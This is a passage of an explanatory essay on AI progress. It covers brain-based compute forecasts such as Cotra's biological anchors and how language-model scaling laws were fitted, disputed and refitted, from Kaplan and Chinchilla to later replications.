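Something other than scale may instead have made the difference. The evidence from anatomy is mixed. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (2024) describes a human cortex with the same layers and proportions of cell types as the cortex of other great apes, as one would expect if it were simply larger. But it also has more cortical areas, and they are more varied. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* connects both changes to brain development. In laboratory-grown tissue, one stage of cell division took 17.5 hours in human cells and 12.8 in chimpanzee cells. Small changes in gene regulation that prolong growth could produce both more neurons and new wiring. Because only one human species survives, biologists cannot easily separate the two effects.

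A third explanation is culture. Humans learn from each other, so knowledge accumulates, and most of what distinguishes a modern engineer from a chimpanzee comes from earlier generations. People 50,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours but no writing, farming or metal tools. The gap in achievement between humans and chimpanzees is therefore much larger than the gap in what one individual of each species could work out alone.

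In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning from others' demonstrations and understanding their intentions. Children that age already have nearly all their neurons, though their brains are still maturing. Having more neurons than the chimpanzees had not yet given them a general advantage.

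Scale still matters alongside culture, because a larger brain may have been what allowed humans to learn so well from each other. But culture weakens the analogy with AI. A language model trains on a large part of humanity's written knowledge from the start, so it doesn't have to cross the threshold at which a species begins to accumulate knowledge. A model three times as large might only absorb the same text somewhat better. Researchers can also test the effect of size much more directly in networks than in apes, by training models of different sizes on the same data.

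### Forecasts based on the brain

Forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when AI would match humans. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to detect edges and motion as the retina does. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He extended the trend in computer prices and predicted that cheap machines would be this powerful in the 2020s.

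This was a very good hardware forecast. Graphics cards costing less than $2,000 passed 10¹⁴ low-precision operations a second in the early 2020s, though owning such a card does not give someone a program that can do what a brain does.

Carlsmith (2020) examined the hardware question in more detail in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the computation needed. One method starts from the synapses. If 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses each receive 0.1 to 1 signals a second, the brain handles 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. At 1 to 100 operations per signal, that makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second would be enough.

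These estimates cover the compute needed to run a brain-like system, not to train one. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, addressed training in her 2020 report on "biological anchors", which are guesses from biology about how much compute it would take to train human-level AI. The simplest anchor is the computation one brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest is all the computation done by animal brains over evolution. For the anchors in between, Cotra assumed a network about as powerful as a brain and estimated how much data it would need. That amount depends on whether the network must act for seconds, weeks or years before its performance can be judged.

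Cotra gave each anchor a weight and compared the resulting estimates with a forecast of available compute. The forecast combined spending, hardware prices and improvements in algorithms. According to *Biological Anchors*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, she estimated a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

GPT-4's training is usually estimated to have taken 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the lifetime anchor. GPT-4 could not do everything an adult can, so a brain's lifetime of computation was not enough with the methods of 2023. Cotra gave this anchor little weight, partly because evolution had prepared the brain before birth, while a network starts from random numbers.

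The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one uses is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He also expected researchers to find new approaches that would make the calculation obsolete, and thought human-level AI would probably arrive earlier than Cotra's dates. Defenders of the report replied that it did not assume AI would come by the route it described. If that route would work by a certain date, one that needed less computation could only bring the date forward, so the estimate was useful as a rough upper bound. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply, and argued that forecasters should not centre their predictions on an upper bound and that 2052 was too late as a median.

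The blogger Nostalgebraist made a different criticism, that such an elaborate model might depend on just one or two inputs. His main concern was the assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper, but he also noticed that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress largely on one paper about image recognition. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part.

The largest error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. In 2025, John Crox compared the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who had updated her model in 2023, with data from Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) summarises the result. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the models. Algorithms improved about threefold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold.

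Suppose that human-level AI needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3 and that growth is constant.

| Growth in effective compute | Factor per year | Time to gain twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6 | 22 years |
| With only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 | 13 years |
| As measured | 10.7 | 12 years |

The date depends more on the growth rate than on the biology. At the forecast rate, moving from one end of Carlsmith's range to the other, a difference of four orders of magnitude, changes the date by about seven years, while correcting the growth rate changes it by ten. Cotra's own median was later than the table implies because she expected growth to slow.

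When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, its estimate moved to 2030. Astral Codex Ten considers this a partial vindication of the method, since correcting one input brings the forecast close to current expectations. It also says Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, although the new paradigm he expected had not appeared. But agreement with current expectations is a weak test, because those expectations are forecasts too. The brain-based anchors remain almost untested, since there is no agreed date on which AI reached human level and so no measured amount of compute to compare them with.

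## What do scaling laws say more compute buys?

More training compute lowers a network's prediction loss. Researchers measure this effect by training many networks of different sizes on the same kind of data and fitting a curve to their losses. According to the best-known curve, a hundredfold increase in compute removes about half of the loss that further training could remove.

### The first power laws

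In an early large study of this kind, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the Chinese company Baidu trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They started with about a thousandth of each training set and roughly doubled the amount of data at each step. The experiments took about 50 years of chip time.

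In all four fields, error fell as a power law in the amount of data. Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, but the measured ones lay between −0.07 and −0.35. Ten times as much data cuts the error by 68% with an exponent of −0.5, by 55% with −0.35, and by 15% with −0.07.

Better network designs lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper. Hestness and colleagues also expected the power law to hold only in the middle of the range of dataset sizes. With very little data, a network does hardly better than guessing, and with enough data, it reaches a level of error that more data can't reduce.

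### OpenAI's three laws

In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by a group at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, extended the method to transformers and to compute. Its models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and its datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages linked in Reddit posts that other users had upvoted.

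The group fitted one law for each measure of scale, with N for parameters, D for tokens of text and C for compute in petaflop/s-days:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Each law assumes that nothing else limits the model. The first assumes plentiful text, the second a large enough network, and the third a good division of compute between network size and amount of text. The large constants depend on the vocabulary and have no deeper meaning. The exponents determine how much an increase in scale improves performance.

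| Quantity increased | Exponent | Loss after a tenfold increase | Loss after a hundredfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% lower | 30% lower | 9,000 times |
| Text | 0.095 | 20% lower | 35% lower | 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 11% lower | 21% lower | 1 million times |

A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050 = 0.89, and a hundredfold increase multiplies it by 100^−0.050 = 0.79. Compute has the smallest exponent because it must be split between more parameters and more text. The OpenAI group found that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73, so ten times the compute should go into a model with 5.4 times as many parameters, trained on only 1.9 times as much text.

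The group recommended building very large models and stopping their training early. They calculated that reaching a given loss takes the least compute if training stops when the model's loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually have reached. Compared with training a smaller model to within 2% of its limit, this took 2.7 times as many parameters but 65% less compute.

### Irreducible loss

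In all three of these formulas, the predicted loss falls towards zero as compute grows without limit. A loss of zero would require a model to predict every token with certainty, which is impossible with ordinary text. After "The capital of France is", one continuation is far more likely than the rest, but after "She opened the door and saw" there are many reasonable ones. If ten tokens are equally likely at some position, the best possible prediction gives each a probability of 1/10, and the average loss there is ln 10, or about 2.3. The irreducible loss of a body of text is this lowest possible loss averaged over all its positions.

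The OpenAI group saw no levelling off in its data but knew that it had to come. It also found that two of its laws would eventually contradict each other. The recommended amount of text grew so slowly that the compute law would at some point predict a lower loss than was possible under the text law. The two lines crossed at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of about 1.7. The group suggested that 1.7 might be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss, though the crossing point could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. It described the crossing point as many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3, announced four months later, used more than a third of that compute.

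Leaving the floor out of a power law matters little within the range of the experiments but makes predictions beyond it much worse. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) compares power laws with and without a floor, each fitted to five small models and then used to predict larger ones. The power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low for a 12-billion-parameter model. Adding a floor reduced the average prediction error on the passages of the Lambada test from 22% to 6% for one version of the model family, and from 22% to 10% for another.

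### How to divide compute between parameters and text

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind revisited how to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and training text. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A model is compute-optimal if its split between parameters and text gives the lowest possible loss for the compute used, and they estimated this split in three ways.

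First, they trained models of fixed sizes, each for four different lengths of time, and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and varied the model size within each. At every budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models could not learn as much and larger ones were trained on too little text. Third, they fitted a single formula to all the final losses. The table shows how each method would divide a hundredfold increase in compute.

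| Method | Growth in parameters | Growth in text |
|---|---|---|
| Best run at each level of compute | 10 times | 10 times |
| Fixed budgets | 9.5 times | 10.5 times |
| Fitted formula | 8 times | 12 times |
| OpenAI's 2020 laws | 29 times | 3.5 times |

Hoffmann and colleagues trace much of the disagreement with OpenAI to the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually towards the end of training, and much of the improvement comes when it is low. OpenAI used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all its models and measured losses along the way. A model measured after 20 billion tokens still had a high learning rate, so its loss was worse than if the run had been planned to end there. Small budgets therefore seemed to need more text than they did, and the need for text seemed to grow slowly as budgets rose.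 OpenAI's models were also smaller, many of them under 100 million parameters.

DeepMind tested the two recommendations at 10²¹ FLOP, where OpenAI's laws predicted an optimal size of 4.7 billion parameters and DeepMind's predicted 2.9 billion. It trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. When DeepMind repeated the fixed-budget experiment on a different collection of web pages and on computer code, the exponents stayed within a few hundredths of an even split.

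### The Chinchilla formula

The formula from the third method is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

and with the published constants it becomes

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The first term, 1.69, is the irreducible loss. Even a perfect predictor would be as uncertain as someone choosing among 5.4 equally likely tokens. The second term is the loss due to having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss due to training on a finite amount of text. The irreducible loss is estimated from the fit, since nobody can train a perfect predictor and measure its loss. Its closeness to OpenAI's guess of 1.7 means little because the two groups used different text and vocabularies. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a partial replication, disputes the fit of the third method.

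The formula shows why Gopher was a poor use of its budget.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from finite parameters | Loss from finite text | Total, with 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.04 | 0.26 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

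The formula calculates these losses as if every developer had used DeepMind's text and methods. The first three models were trained on about the same amount of text, so most of their avoidable loss came from the text term, which more parameters could not reduce. Megatron-Turing NLG, built by Microsoft and Nvidia, had three times as many parameters as GPT-3, but its calculated loss is only 0.01 lower. Chinchilla's smaller size added 0.03 to the parameter term, but its additional training text cut the text term by 0.09.

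Since compute is roughly 6 × N × D, Gopher could have had 1% fewer parameters and trained on about 1% more text with the same compute. The smaller network would raise the loss by 1% × 0.34 × 0.052, or 0.0002, and the extra text would lower it by 1% × 0.28 × 0.251, or 0.0007. Shifting compute from parameters to text keeps reducing the loss until the two effects are equal. Because the exponents 0.34 and 0.28 are similar, the effects stay roughly equal as compute grows only if parameters and text grow at about the same rate.

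If only the number of parameters or only the amount of training text grows, the other limits how far the loss can fall. With Chinchilla's amount of text, no number of parameters would bring the loss below 1.85, and with Chinchilla's number of parameters, no amount of text would bring it below 1.77. With 10,000 times Chinchilla's compute, a developer could reach a loss of 1.86 by increasing only the parameters, 1.79 by increasing only the text, or 1.75 by multiplying both by 100.

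Loss changes little near the optimum, however. The third method gave 40 billion parameters as the best size for Gopher's compute budget, and the other two gave about 70 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the upper end partly because the smaller model would have needed even more text. By the formula, the 40-billion-parameter model's loss would have been lower by less than 0.01.

Chinchilla beat Gopher, as predicted. It had a lower loss on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of test texts, and did better on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. On BIG-bench, a set of 62 varied tasks, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. The calculated difference in loss is only 3%, so a small percentage change in loss can accompany a substantial change in test scores.

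### Twenty tokens per parameter

By DeepMind's first method, parameters and training tokens should grow in proportion, at a little over 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a compute-optimal model of GPT-3's size would need 3.7 trillion tokens, 12 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. A trillion-parameter model would need 21 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

With exactly 20 tokens per parameter, the compute rule becomes C = 120 × N², so the best number of parameters, N, is the square root of C/120. For GPT-4's compute, usually estimated at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that would be about 410 billion parameters and 8.2 trillion tokens. These figures are recommendations for a standard network with that compute budget, and GPT-4's actual design may be quite different.

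As *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses, the ratio is best only for minimising training loss with a fixed amount of training compute. It does not account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 21,000 per parameter. The Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.05 for it, compared with 1.95 for a model trained with the same compute at the recommended ratio. But that model would have about 55 billion parameters and need over 30 times as much compute for each token it generates. A developer with many users may therefore prefer the smaller model despite its higher loss.

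### Two hundredfold steps

Suppose a developer increases Chinchilla's compute a hundredfold twice, each time using ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text. The two steps are the same length on a logarithmic axis, and each is as large as the conventional step between whole-numbered GPT models.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
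| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.247 | 1.94 |
| After one step | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.124 | 1.81 |
| After two steps | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 0.062 | 1.75 |

The first step lowers the total loss by 0.12 and the second by only 0.06, but each step halves the excess loss.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) derives that if a developer always divides compute in the best way, the excess loss is a power law in compute with exponent −αβ/(α + β). This is why multiplying compute by a given amount always reduces the excess loss by a constant factor. With DeepMind's values, the exponent is −0.34 × 0.28/0.62, or −0.154, so a tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the excess loss and a hundredfold increase removes 51%.

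OpenAI's exponent of 0.050 does not directly contradict this, because it describes the whole loss in a formula with no irreducible term. Applied to Chinchilla's calculated loss of 1.94, it would give 1.54 after one hundredfold increase in compute and 1.22 after a second, both well below DeepMind's estimate of the irreducible loss. Both formulas can fit small models fairly well and still give very different predictions for large ones.

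The second step adds a hundred times as many operations as the first but reduces total loss by half as much. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how useful the lower loss is. The second step also goes beyond most estimates of the compute used in the largest training runs so far, and both steps are far outside the range of the models DeepMind used for the fit.

### Predicting a large run from small ones

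The practical value of a scaling law lies in predicting a model's loss before anyone pays to train it. OpenAI did this with GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, its engineers fitted a power law with a floor,

L(C) = aCᵇ + c,

to smaller models trained by the same methods. The constant c is the irreducible loss, and b is negative. None of these models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit was 2 × 10²¹, about half the usual estimate for GPT-2.

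The engineers made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any of its early results. They measured loss on OpenAI's own computer code, which they had kept out of the training data so that the model would not have seen the test. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the predicted curve. OpenAI's chart of the result sets GPT-4's compute to 1, so readers can see the ratios between the models' compute but not the number of operations. OpenAI did not give the error as a percentage, and outsiders could not check when it had made the prediction.

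In 2026 Marin, a project that develops language models in public, ran a more open test. It trained a family of models called Delphi with budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, using a fixed recipe that sets the model size and training settings for each budget. The largest model had 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. Before that run finished, the team registered a forecast of its final loss. Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* reports that the forecast was within 0.2% of the result and used 300 times less compute than the run.

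The 0.2% figure overstates how good the forecast is, because much of the loss is a floor that hardly needs predicting. Still, the error is small even compared with the improvement alone. By the Chinchilla formula, a 300-fold increase ending at Delphi's size would lower the loss by about 0.46. An error of 0.2% is about 0.004, or 1% of that fall. The comparison is rough because Delphi's text and design differ from Chinchilla's.

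Marin kept the recipe and the mixture of training text constant across the family, and a scaling law should work best under those conditions. It also registered a forecast for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, at the same budget of 10²³ FLOP. The forecast was a loss of 2.252, and the finished model had a lower loss, according to Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. The difference was good for the project but was still a forecasting error.

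The same method works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) applies it to networks that analyse particle collisions. The researchers fitted a law to models trained with less than 10¹⁹ FLOP and then trained five more, the largest with 113 times as much compute as any model in the fit. The average error in the predicted loss was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%.

### Comparing two generations

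All these forecasts stayed within one family of models. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent makes the error grow with each further order of magnitude, and that changing the text or the training method can change the curve itself. If two generations share the same kind of data, architecture and training method, a scaling law therefore supports the claim that the one trained with more compute, used well, should have a lower loss, by roughly the calculated amount.

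Some of these conditions matter more than others. In OpenAI's 2020 experiments, a network's proportions hardly mattered, and the gap between loss on the web pages used for training and loss on books and Wikipedia stayed nearly constant as both fell. A law fitted to one kind of text can therefore help predict loss on others. It is less likely to hold across larger changes in design. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025), a survey of more than 50 studies, finds that mixture-of-experts models and models that look up documents, among others, often depart from the usual patterns.

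If OpenAI had trained both GPT-3 and GPT-4 with DeepMind's text and methods, the Chinchilla formula would give GPT-3 a loss of 2.00. GPT-4's loss would be 1.84, assuming 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter. About 0.04 of the difference would come from a better balance between parameters and training text, which OpenAI could have achieved with GPT-3's compute budget. The other 0.13 or so would come from the 67-fold increase in compute.

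GPT-5 used about two and a half times GPT-4's estimated compute, which under the formula would reduce the excess loss by only 13%. This figure excludes the gains from reinforcement learning because these laws describe only pretraining.

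## How far can a fitted scaling law be trusted?

Many different curves look like straight lines on a log-log chart over a short range. A good-looking fit is therefore weak evidence that a relation is a power law, and even weaker evidence that it will continue beyond the last data point. Since 2022, several groups have refitted the best-known scaling laws, and their results show which parts of the laws depend on the fitting method.

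### Straight lines on log-log charts

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew 100 numbers each from a power law, a log-normal distribution and an exponential distribution. All three samples looked roughly straight on log-log axes. They also drew 10,000 numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5 and estimated the exponent by a common method, fitting a straight line to the logarithm of a histogram. Their estimates fell between 1.2 and 1.5, with small margins of error that did not reveal the mistake.

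Clauset and colleagues studied how often values of different sizes occur, such as the populations of cities. Their advice to test a power law against rival curves also applies to curves of loss against scale, though their specific corrections do not. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, compared a power law with an exponential curve, allowing each to level off at a floor. The power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller when they varied the amount of training data, and 5 to 100 times smaller, with one exception, when they varied the number of parameters. These results rule out an exponential fairly convincingly, but not other curves, such as a power law that bends.

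There is also no agreed theory for calculating where a scaling law should end. A popular explanation is that scaling laws reflect power laws in the data, such as word frequencies. But Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on random walks through randomly connected graphs, which contain no power laws, and the loss still followed a power law.

### Logarithms and floors

Researchers often take logarithms so that they can fit a straight line, but this changes how much each error counts. Suppose the floor is 1.7 and two models have losses of 2.7 and 1.8, so their excess losses are 1.0 and 0.1. If both measurements are 0.02 too high, the natural logarithm of the excess is wrong by 0.02 for the first model and 0.18 for the second. A least-squares fit squares these errors, so the second model's error counts about 85 times as much. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*,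 advise against the method for this reason, though they found it very common.

Taking logarithms of the whole loss, without subtracting a floor, largely avoids this problem but causes a bigger one. Suppose a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss from 3.0 to 2.5. Each row below uses a different floor and a curve that passes exactly through both measurements.

| Assumed floor | Exponent | Predicted loss with 100 times more compute | Predicted loss with 10,000 times more compute |
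|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 2.08 | 1.74 |
| 1.7 | 0.105 | 2.19 | 2.00 |
| 2.0 | 0.151 | 2.25 | 2.13 |

The exponent almost quadruples between the first row and the last, although every row fits the same measurements. A higher exponent also goes with a higher predicted loss here, because the loss falls quickly towards a nearby floor. Two published exponents are therefore comparable only if both fits treat the floor the same way.

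Barkeshli and colleagues found a similar effect in Pythia, a family of open language models. They fitted a scaling law to six models, each trained on 300 billion tokens of the same text. Leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent and made the mean squared error almost ten times as large.

### Why OpenAI and DeepMind disagreed

OpenAI estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated an exponent of about 0.5 and attributed much of the gap to OpenAI's learning-rate schedule, but two studies from 2024 found that other factors mattered more.

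*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes the difference between OpenAI's and DeepMind's exponents to OpenAI's decision to leave embeddings out of its counts, combined with the small size of its models. For example, if a very small network's width and number of layers both increase tenfold, the parameters in its layers increase 1,000-fold, but its embeddings only tenfold. Nearly all of its parameters are embeddings, so the total also grows about tenfold, and DeepMind's rule would require about ten times as much training text. Someone who ignores embeddings would record 1,000 times as many parameters and 10,000 times as much compute. Since 1,000 is 10,000 to the power 0.75, DeepMind's rule would then produce almost exactly OpenAI's exponent.

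By Pearce and Song's formula, embeddings account for half the parameters in a 20-million-parameter model but less than 4% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is about the size of the largest in OpenAI's study. When they simulated DeepMind's law over OpenAI's range of model sizes without counting embeddings, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted embeddings and 0.74 when they didn't.

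The two groups' exponents for loss against compute are also easier to reconcile than they look. Pearce and Song compare OpenAI's exponent of 0.057, before a correction for batch size, with 0.155 or 0.178 for DeepMind, depending on the fit used. When they left out embeddings, used OpenAI's model sizes and dropped the floor on loss, DeepMind's law gave exponents of 0.066 to 0.069.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues investigated the disagreement in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), using more than 900 training runs on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They began with a set-up close to OpenAI's and corrected it step by step. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages.

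| Set-up | Exponent for model size | Growth in parameters for 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Close to OpenAI's | 0.835 | 47 times |
| Also count the last layer | 0.706 | 26 times |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.602 | 16 times |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 14 times |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.497 | 10 times |

The first row is higher than 0.73 because OpenAI's uncorrected exponent was 0.88, and 0.73 was its value after an adjustment for batch size.

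The last layer computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI's networks used the same weights for this layer and the embeddings, which may be why OpenAI left out the layer's arithmetic along with the embeddings when it estimated compute. The omission understated compute by about 10% for the larger models in the experiment and about 90% for the smallest.

The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises to its full value. In OpenAI's set-up it lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens, as much text as some small models should have been trained on in total. Small models had to train longer than was ideal to finish the warm-up, so they seemed to need more text than they did. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warm-up tokens as it had parameters.

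The optimiser settings caused a similar problem. With OpenAI's batch size of about 524,000 tokens, small models trained to the best stopping point had received only a few hundred parameter updates. When Porian and colleagues chose a batch size and learning rate for each model size, their law predicted a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's for the same compute. They kept the learning rate constant during training, so getting DeepMind's exponent did not require the decay schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues had emphasised, although decay does still lower the loss.

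The two studies agree that OpenAI's way of counting parameters and compute was a major cause, and Barkeshli and colleagues found the same in networks of only two layers. Porian and colleagues have the stronger evidence on warm-up and optimiser settings, because their experiments used about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song's. How much each factor contributed is less certain, since the answer may depend on the order in which researchers apply the corrections.

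All of these problems fade as models grow, so they tilted the fitted line and distorted the exponent. An error that affected every model equally would have shifted the line up or down instead. The tilt matters more the further someone extends the line. A difference of 0.23 in the exponent changes the recommended model size by a factor of 3 over a hundredfold extrapolation and a factor of 8 over a 10,000-fold one.

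### The replication of Chinchilla's third method

The third method in DeepMind's study, which produced the Chinchilla formula, gave a different result from the other two for how many parameters to use. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a partial replication by researchers at Epoch AI, traced the difference to an error in the fitting.

DeepMind had not released its data, so the replicators recovered them from a chart in the paper. Each point's position gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs and set aside five outliers, which had unusually high losses and very little text for their size. Their fit to the other 240 was

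L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

The published formula is 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28. Rounding explains part of the poor fit. DeepMind's more precise value for the last exponent was 0.2849, and shortening it to 0.28 makes the last term 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. The rest comes from the fitting software, which stopped before finding the best values because DeepMind averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. DeepMind's researchers confirmed this, so the finding does not depend only on data read from a chart.

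The early stop also explains why DeepMind's margins of error were so small. DeepMind reported that the exponent for model size lay between 0.454 and 0.455, a range so narrow that the replicators calculated it would require about 600,000 training runs. They estimated the exponent at 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.02.

Correcting the fit did not overturn DeepMind's main recommendation. The corrected fit calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, as the first two methods do, whereas the faulty fit implied about 70. Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher was measured directly, so it never depended on the formula. The correction changed the predicted gains from scale much more than it changed the recommendation.

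| Model | Loss with published constants | Loss with refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| GPT-4, assuming 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Chinchilla with 100 times the parameters and text | 1.75 | 1.85 |

The two versions predict nearly the same loss for GPT-3, but their predictions differ by 0.10 for the largest model. With the refitted constants, the predicted drop in loss from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is 0.11 instead of 0.17, about a third smaller. The refit also predicts that a hundredfold increase in compute removes a larger share of the loss above the floor, 56% instead of 51%, but there is less to remove because the floor is higher.

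### Different choices, different laws

Few scaling studies could be checked this way. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers, of which 45 gave a fitted law. Only 28 described how they fitted their curves, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 released scores or trained models. Most papers that stated their number of data points used fewer than 50, and some used as few as four.

Li and colleagues then refitted DeepMind's formula to three sets of results: the points recovered from DeepMind's chart, the runs of Porian and colleagues, and their own new models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. They changed one choice at a time. The fitted law changed greatly when they used the same learning rate for every model size instead of the best one for each, and when they dropped all models above about 100 million parameters.

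One of their tests shows how a fit can reproduce the assumptions behind an experiment. When they kept only models with at most 18 training tokens per parameter, the fitted law gave a recommended ratio below 18 at large scales, and when they kept only those with at least 22, the ratio was above 22. A researcher who expects a certain ratio and trains models only near it may therefore appear to confirm it.

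The fitted constants also depended on where the search for them began. On the points from DeepMind's chart, a search that began at DeepMind's published constants ended close to them, although a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. When Li and colleagues tried the formula OpenAI had used in 2020 to combine parameters and text, it repeatedly gave the absurd result that the best amount of training data was a single data point.

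Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve of loss against text for each model size in DeepMind's data. Most of the exponents came out between 0.3 and 0.6, whereas DeepMind's formula assumes one exponent for all sizes. The exponents also depended on the range of data included in the fit. The usual confidence intervals leave out this uncertainty because they assume that the chosen range is right. Barkeshli and colleagues recommend replacing DeepMind's formula with a small neural network that learns the shape of the loss surface. In their test, this almost halved the squared error on runs held back from the fit. But these runs were a random fifth of the data, so the test measured how well the method fills gaps between known runs, not how well it predicts larger ones.

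Most of these refits concern the best split between parameters and text, which is much harder to determine than the loss. Loss is nearly flat around the best split, so small measurement errors can move the apparent optimum a long way. By contrast, when Barkeshli and colleagues used their neural network to estimate how the lowest achievable loss falls with compute, they got an exponent of 0.16, close to the 0.178 from the refitted formula.

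### Bends in the curve

A power law with a floor always falls, and it falls more slowly as scale grows. Some real curves get worse before they get better, or stay flat for a while and then drop steeply. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that allows for this. With one bend, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f).

Here x is the scale, y is the measure of performance and a is the floor. When x is far below d, the last factor is close to 1 and the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. When x is far above d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The constant f determines how sharp the bend is, and each additional bend adds another factor of the same form.

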